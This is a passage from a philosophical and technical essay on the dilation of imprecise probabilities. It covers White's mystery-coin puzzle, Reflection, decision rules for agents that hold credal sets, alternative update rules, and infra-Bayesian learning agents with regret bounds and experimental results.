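This hedge is also available to an agent whose beliefs have dilated. For such an agent, the expected value of guessing heads ranges from almost minus one euro to almost plus one, while a random guess is worth exactly zero under every member of its set. If it is cautious, it will guess at random. An agent that still gives H1 a probability of exactly 1/2 has less reason to randomize, because it also values always guessing heads at zero. Pedersen and Wheeler observe that ignoring the first toss would also have an expected loss of zero in the dependent-toss example, where they think the agent should dilate.

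The game also doesn't show that 1/2 is a safe probability to bet on. Suppose b is 0.2, and after each match the agent pays 40 cents for a ticket that pays a euro if the fair coin landed heads. At a probability of 1/2, the expected gain is 10 cents per ticket, but the agent will lose 20 cents per ticket on average.

### The argument from Reflection

White has another argument, which still has force if the announcement is relevant. It uses the Reflection Principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Roughly, an agent that knows what its credence in something will be later should adopt that credence now. There are exceptions for agents that expect to forget things or reason badly, but they do not apply here. In the mystery-coin example, the agent knows that its credence in H1 will cover nearly the whole unit interval whichever announcement it hears, so by Reflection it should have that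 credence before the announcement. But then it would be disregarding its knowledge that the coin is fair.

Joyce replies that the agent does not know what its later state of belief will be. Every member of the set gives H1 the same probability as H2 after a match and the same probability as T2 after a split. The intervals for H1 are the same in both cases, but the sets that produce them differ. The member with b = 0.9 gives H1 probability 0.9 after a match and 0.1 after a split, and the member with b = 0.1 does the reverse. Each member also satisfies Reflection, since b and 1 − b average to 1/2.

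Topey objects that differences of this kind do not normally block Reflection, and gives an example with precise credences. Mark is trying to remember who came to a party, with credences of 0.3 for Amanda, 0.7 for Becky and 0.7 for Carl. Tomorrow a friend will tell him either that Amanda and Becky were both there or both absent, or that Amanda and Carl were both there or both absent. Either way, his credence that Amanda came will rise to 0.5. His overall state will depend on which he hears, but Topey thinks he should clearly raise that credence to 0.5 today.

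The example is less like the coin puzzle than it looks. If a precise agent conditions on what it hears, its present probability is the average of its possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is, so if those are all 0.5, the present one must be too. Mark's 0.3 is out of date because he has not yet taken account of his friend's promise, which rules out some guest lists. In the mystery-coin example, the agent has nothing left to take into account. The averaging rule holds for every member of its credal set, and it does not follow that the agent should adopt the later interval.

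Topey also argues that Joyce's reply has an unacceptable consequence. After a match, the agent has the same attitude to H1 as to H2, and after a split, it has the same attitude to H1 as to T2. The announcement doesn't change its attitude to H2 or to T2. So if its attitude to H1 depends on which announcement it hears, its attitudes to H2 and T2 must have differed all along, although it has no evidence for either. A defender of Joyce can accept this conclusion. Most members of the set give H2 and T2 different probabilities, but for every member that favours heads, another favours tails by the same amount. The agent as a whole favours neither, which seems to be all that the lack of evidence requires.

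In a more recent response, *Time-slice Bayesianism as a potential solution to the problem of dilation*, Fischer (2025) proposes that an agent's credences today are a function of its total evidence today and a fundamental prior set of credences, and are not by definition yesterday's credences after an update. On this view, the credence of 1/2 and the later interval belong to different bodies of evidence, and Fischer argues that cases like White's lose much of their intuitive appeal as a result. But if the function is ordinary conditioning, the intervals are the same as before, and an agent that can choose whether to hear the announcement still has to decide whether it wants evidence that will leave it with the wider interval.

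### Losing opinions without probabilities

Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a version of White's puzzle arises without any numbers. This weakens the puzzle as a reason to represent beliefs by something other than sets of probabilities. Their agent only makes judgements of the form "I am at least as confident in A as in B", and it can decline to compare two propositions. It is equally confident in heads and tails on the fair coin, but makes no comparison between heads and tails on the mystery coin. After learning E, it compares A with B as it previously compared "A and E" with "B and E".

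Suppose that hearing "match" left this agent equally confident in H1 and T1. Then it must already have been equally confident in two heads and two tails. Eva and Stern add a weak principle that an agent equally confident in "A but not B" and "B but not A" is also equally confident in A and B. If A is H1 and B is T2, "A but not B" is two heads and "B but not A" is two tails, so the agent must be equally confident in H1 and T2. By the same reasoning, it must be equally confident in T1 and H2. Since it is equally confident in H1 and T1, it must also be equally confident in H2 and T2, but it declined to make that comparison. So the agent must lose its judgement about the fair coin when it hears "match", and a similar argument applies to "split".

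Dropping the added principle does not help much. Eva and Stern argue that if the agent keeps its judgement after a match, it will lose that judgement when it learns how the mystery coin landed, which has even less to do with the fair coin.

They conclude that an agent must sometimes depart from known chances, make comparisons for which it has no evidence, or violate Reflection. They do not choose between these, but they point out that violating Reflection may be less serious here than it sounds. The agent merely keeps an opinion that its later self will lack, rather than ignoring a definite judgement that it knows it will make later. On the other hand, the later self lacks the opinion because it has more evidence, which is normally a reason to defer to it.

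Some cases of dilation do not arise in this setting. If the agent knows that the first coin is more likely to land heads than tails, but knows nothing about the second, conditioning its credal set on "match" still removes the judgement that heads is more likely. Eva and Stern find that an agent with only comparative judgements can keep that judgement without violating any of their basic norms, so in that case the loss does come from using sets of probabilities.

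## What does dilation mean for an artificial agent that reasons with sets of probabilities?

An artificial agent needs a rule for turning its credal set into a choice, so its designer can't leave open how it should act when its beliefs dilate, as a philosopher can for a person. A common rule is the *worst-case rule*, or Gamma-maximin, which selects the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. It accounts for the preferences in Ellsberg's urn, where red has a probability of 1/3 but blue might have a probability of 0. But an agent that follows this rule and conditions its credal set can lose money because of dilation.

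### Paying not to know

In the mystery-coin example, suppose the bias b can be anything from 0 to 1 and the agent is offered the same ticket as with the dependent tosses, which costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if the fair coin landed heads. Before the announcement, the ticket's expected profit is again 10 cents under every probability in the set, so the agent buys it. Afterwards, the probability of heads is b given "match" and 1 − b given "split". In both cases the lowest expected profit is minus 40 cents, so the agent refuses the ticket.

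An agent that foresees this will compare 10 cents for buying now with nothing for listening first, and will pay up to 10 cents not to hear the announcement. If it has to listen, it abandons the plan it rated best:

| Plan | Expected gain in cents | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Buy after either announcement | 10 | 10 |
| Buy only after "match" | 50b − 20 | −20 |
| Buy only after "split" | 30 − 50b | −20 |
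| Never buy | 0 | 0 |

The plan to buy the ticket after either announcement is safe because no single mystery coin makes it a bad buy in both cases. But the agent's worst case changes with the announcement. After it hears "match", the worst case is a mystery coin that always lands tails, and after it hears "split", the worst case is one that always lands heads.

An agent that does not look ahead can miss a good bet or, worse, take a certain loss. Suppose it buys the ticket and hears the announcement, and someone then offers it 5 cents for the ticket. Keeping the ticket is worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent sells, losing 35 cents overall whichever announcement it heard.

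### Is the decision rule to blame?

The interval for heads widens whatever decision rule the agent uses, but the sale at 5 cents depends on the worst-case rule. If the lower and upper probabilities are only the agent's highest buying price and lowest selling price, it will keep the ticket, since its selling price has risen to a dollar. Gong and Meng consider dilation much less worrying on this reading, because a wider interval only keeps the agent out of some bets. They find it more troubling if the interval is meant to estimate a true probability. In this example, though, staying out of a bet still costs the agent an expected 10 cents.

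Pedersen and Wheeler gave a starker example in 2015. An agent must choose between a one-dollar bet at even odds and a certain loss of 50 cents. The event has probability 1/2, so the bet has an expected value of zero and the agent prefers it to the loss. Learning the result of a fair coin toss then dilates the event's probability to the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. The bet's lowest expected value is now minus 80 cents, so the agent chooses the certain loss.

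According to Pedersen and Wheeler, Seidenfeld responded in 2004 by rejecting the worst-case rule and keeping dilation. One alternative to that rule is *E-admissibility*, which allows any option that is best under at least one member of the credal set. After a match, buying the 40-cent ticket is best if b is above 0.4 and refusing it is best if b is below 0.4, so the agent may do either. Pedersen and Wheeler note that E-admissibility sometimes permits an agent to turn down free information but never requires it to.

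A machine still has to pick one of the permitted options. Pedersen and Wheeler mention a tie-breaker, which is to maximize expected utility under the least informative of the eligible probability functions. This removes any reason to avoid free information. In the mystery-coin example, the natural candidate is the function with b = 1/2. The agent would keep its whole credal set but use only this function to decide, so it would buy the ticket, just as it would if it had followed White's advice and adopted a precise credence.

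Pedersen and Wheeler doubt that a rational agent must always accept free information. Even an agent with a single probability function can have reason to refuse it if its probabilities don't add up over infinitely many possibilities. Suppose that an event E and its negation each have probability 1/2. E's probability is divided among the cells of an infinite partition, but not-E has probability zero within each cell. A bet against E at even odds then looks fair beforehand, but E is certain given any cell, so the bet looks sure to lose whichever cell the agent learns. The usual remedy is to forbid such probability functions, whereas Seidenfeld's remedy for dilation is to change the decision rule. Pedersen and Wheeler see no good reason to treat the two problems differently. For a computer with finitely many states, though, only dilation is a practical concern.

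### Changing the update

Another option is to keep the worst-case rule and change how the agent learns. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2004) argued that an agent with a credal set is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant. An agent that ignores the announcement about the coins will buy the ticket and keep its 10 cents. But ignoring the announcement isn't sensible for every bet. After "match", a ticket on the fair coin and a ticket on the mystery coin pay out in exactly the same cases, yet an agent that ignores the announcement would pay up to 50 cents for the first and nothing for the second.

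In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern treat the worst-case rule as a game against a bookie who picks a probability function from the set. The agent does best to buy the ticket whatever it hears if the bookie has to choose b before the announcement, but to refuse if the bookie can wait for the announcement. Conditioning every member of the set and then applying the worst-case rule amounts to assuming that the bookie can wait. That assumption seems wrong for the mystery coin, whose bias was fixed before anyone tossed it.

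*Uncertainty, Learning and the 'Problem' of Dilation* (Bradley and Steele 2013) considers both changing how agents update and restricting them to credal sets that cannot dilate. The restriction would be severe, because an agent that did not know the direction of a correlation would often have to act as if it did.

Gong and Meng compare conditioning with two other update rules and find that whether dilation occurs depends on which rule the agent uses. Conditioning sets the upper probability of A given B to the largest value of p(A and B)/p(B) across the set. Dempster's rule divides the largest value of p(A and B) by the largest value of p(B), even if they come from different members of the set. The Geometric rule finds the lower probability by dividing the smallest value of p(A and B) by the smallest value of p(B). In each case, doing the same calculation for not-A and subtracting the result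 from 1 gives the other bound.

They apply the rules to three examples:

- A boxer fights a wrestler, and someone tosses a fair coin. The agent knows nothing about the fight or its connection with the coin. A witness then says whether "heads" and "the boxer wins" had the same truth value.
- One of three prisoners, chosen at random, will live. Prisoner A asks a guard to name one of the other two who will die. If A is the one who will live, the guard can name either, and A does not know which the guard would prefer.
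- In an invented election poll, 40% of people give both their party and their preferred candidate, 20% give only their party, 20% give only their candidate, and 20% give neither. The agent then learns a voter's party.

By symmetry, the results are the same whatever the agent learns:

| Event | Before | Conditioning | Dempster's rule | Geometric rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin landed heads | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | Undefined |
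| Boxer won | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | Undefined |
| Prisoner A will live | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Voter prefers Clinton | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.29 to 0.71 | 0.33 to 0.67 |

Dempster's rule leaves the fair coin's probability unchanged, but it also gives the boxer a probability of exactly 1/2 whatever the witness says. Gong and Meng call this *contraction* and think it should be as unsettling as dilation, since the agent gains precision from an experiment whose result makes no difference. Contraction also creates a conflict between plans and choices, because a worst-case agent would refuse a 40-cent ticket on the boxer before the witness reports but buy it after either report.

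The prisoner example is worse, because under Dempster's rule A's chance of living rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the guard gives. An agent using this rule would sell a ticket that pays a dollar if A lives for 40 cents before the guard answers and buy it back for 45 cents afterwards, losing 5 cents for certain. The Geometric rule fails in the opposite direction, because A's chance drops to 0 after either answer.

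Gong and Meng prove that conditioning never moves an interval entirely above its old position for every result of the experiment, or entirely below it for every result. But conditioning gives the widest intervals of the three rules. It also preserves complete ignorance. If the interval for A's probability starts as the whole range from 0 to 1, it stays that way after any observation with positive lower probability. The Geometric rule has the same limitation. Dempster's rule can narrow such an interval, but it can also lead to certain losses, so none of the three rules both avoids certain loss and allows learning from complete ignorance.

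Dempster's rule would not help with the mystery coin either. The probability of a match is 1/2 under every member of that credal set, so dividing one maximum by the other gives the same result as conditioning, and heads dilates as before, though Gong and Meng define the rule only for a class of credal sets that excludes this one. The rule avoids dilation in the boxing example because the agent knows nothing about how the coin and the fight are related, which leaves the probability of agreement anywhere between 0 and 1.

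### Keeping track of what did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism, which the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, offers a different update. The main guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. This is unrealistic when the world contains people, other machines and the agent itself, because a complete description of that world would be too large for the agent to handle. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some regularities and leave everything else open. It corresponds to a set of probability functions, and the agent evaluates each plan by its worst case across the set.

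Kosoy does not condition every member of the set because doing so causes the problem in the ticket example, where an agent that planned for every contingency in advance would act differently from one that updated first and then chose. Kosoy credits the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler with an equivalent update in 1993, and regards combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory as the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism.

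The update needs more than a set of probability functions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each member of the set is a pair (m, c). The *measure* m assigns weights to possible histories, as a probability function does, but the weights need not add up to 1. The *offset* c is an amount of utility. A plan's value under the pair is its expected utility under m, plus c.

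At the start, m is an ordinary probability function and c is zero. When the agent observes an event L, each pair changes as follows:

(m, c) becomes (m restricted to L, c + the expected utility under m outside L).

The agent keeps only the measure's weight on L and adds to the offset the utility it expected in the outcomes that did not occur. It then rescales the whole set at once, which does not affect how it ranks its options. Ordinary conditioning instead rescales each member separately and discards the utility from the other outcomes.

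Suppose the agent hears "match", and had planned to buy the ticket after "split". For the member with bias b, the expected gain in the split branch is 30 − 50b cents, which becomes the offset. Buying now contributes 50b − 20 cents, because a match had probability 1/2 and the gain given a match is 100b − 40. The scores are

- buy: (50b − 20) + (30 − 50b) = 10 for every b, and
- refuse: 0 + (30 − 50b), which is −20 in the worst case.

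So the agent buys, as it planned. The uncertainty about b cancels out, because a bias that makes the ticket a bad buy after a match makes it a good buy after a split. The scores are the same as in the table of plans because the update in effect compares complete plans that agree about the branch that did not happen.

If the agent had instead planned to refuse after "split", the offset would be zero. Buying would score −20 in the worst case and refusing would score 0, so the agent would refuse. The update therefore helps the agent keep to a good plan but not find one. "Never buy" is as stable as "always buy" but worth 10 cents less, so the agent has to compare whole plans before the announcement.

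An agent that keeps to its best plan after updating has no reason to pay to avoid free information. It can always plan to act as if it had heard nothing, and if that plan is the best, it will still follow it after the update. This restores the freedom to ignore an observation, which Savage took for granted.

The drawback is that the agent's choice now depends on its plans for outcomes that did not happen. Two agents could start with the same credal set, hear the same announcement and face the same offer, yet one would buy and the other refuse, only because they had different plans for "split". Many people would say those plans no longer matter. A designer also has to make the agent keep track of the utility it expected in branches it has already ruled out.

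The updated scores are also not ordinary opinions about the fair coin. Aryal and colleagues rescale the scores so that a constant utility of 0 scores 0 and a constant utility of 1 scores 1. On that scale, if the agent had planned to buy after "split", buying after "match" is worth 60 cents and refusing is worth nothing. Those are the values an agent would assign if it were certain of heads. The update avoids the bad consequences of dilation by preserving a plan, but it does not leave the agent with a sensible estimate of 1/2.

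### Recent work on learning agents

Kosoy has said that good learning algorithms matter more in practice than a good update rule, and much of the later work is about learning. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions, or "arms". Each arm has its own credal set over possible outcomes, initially unknown to the agent, and in each round an adversary can choose any distribution from that set. For example, a system that sets a city's traffic lights can learn roughly how many people drive to the beach or the cinema in total, but not how they will divide between the two on a given day.

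*Regret* here measures how far the agent's total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the credal sets. For a broad class of problems, regret under Kosoy's algorithm grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to a more general setting that includes episodic reinforcement learning. For T episodes with finitely many states and actions, they reduce the regret bound from about T^(2/3) to about T^(1/2), but their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give an efficient algorithm with square-root regret for a special case in which the reward and the constraints on outcomes are linear. They also show that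 several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so those versions probably have no efficient algorithm.

Dilation can rarely cause problems in these settings. In a bandit problem, the agent chooses an arm before it observes anything about the current round. In Appel and Kosoy's version of reinforcement learning, an action is a complete policy for an episode, so the agent commits to it before the episode begins.

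Aryal and colleagues built a small agent that uses the infra-Bayesian update. With only one pair in its set, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent. In another test, one arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism resets both probabilities at every step. The agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, although a uniform prior would also favour the second arm.

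Their most informative experiment involves a trap. One arm pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also has some chance of a catastrophic reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worst, while the Bayesian agents start with a definite probability. The table shows the results for Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward:

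| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly mistaken prior, but no better than one with an accurate prior. When nearly all worlds are safe, its caution gives it about a hundred times the median regret of the accurate Bayesian agent. Because Aryal and colleagues compare their agent only with Bayesian ones, these results are good evidence about the benefits and drawbacks of preparing for the worst case, but not about dilation. Testing whether the offset helps would require comparing two agents that both use the worst-case rule, one with the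 infra-Bayesian update and the other conditioning every member of its set.

They mention neither dilation nor Pedersen and Wheeler, and no infra-Bayesian text seems to discuss either by name. So the case for infra-Bayesianism as an answer to dilation depends on how its update works in examples like the 40-cent ticket.
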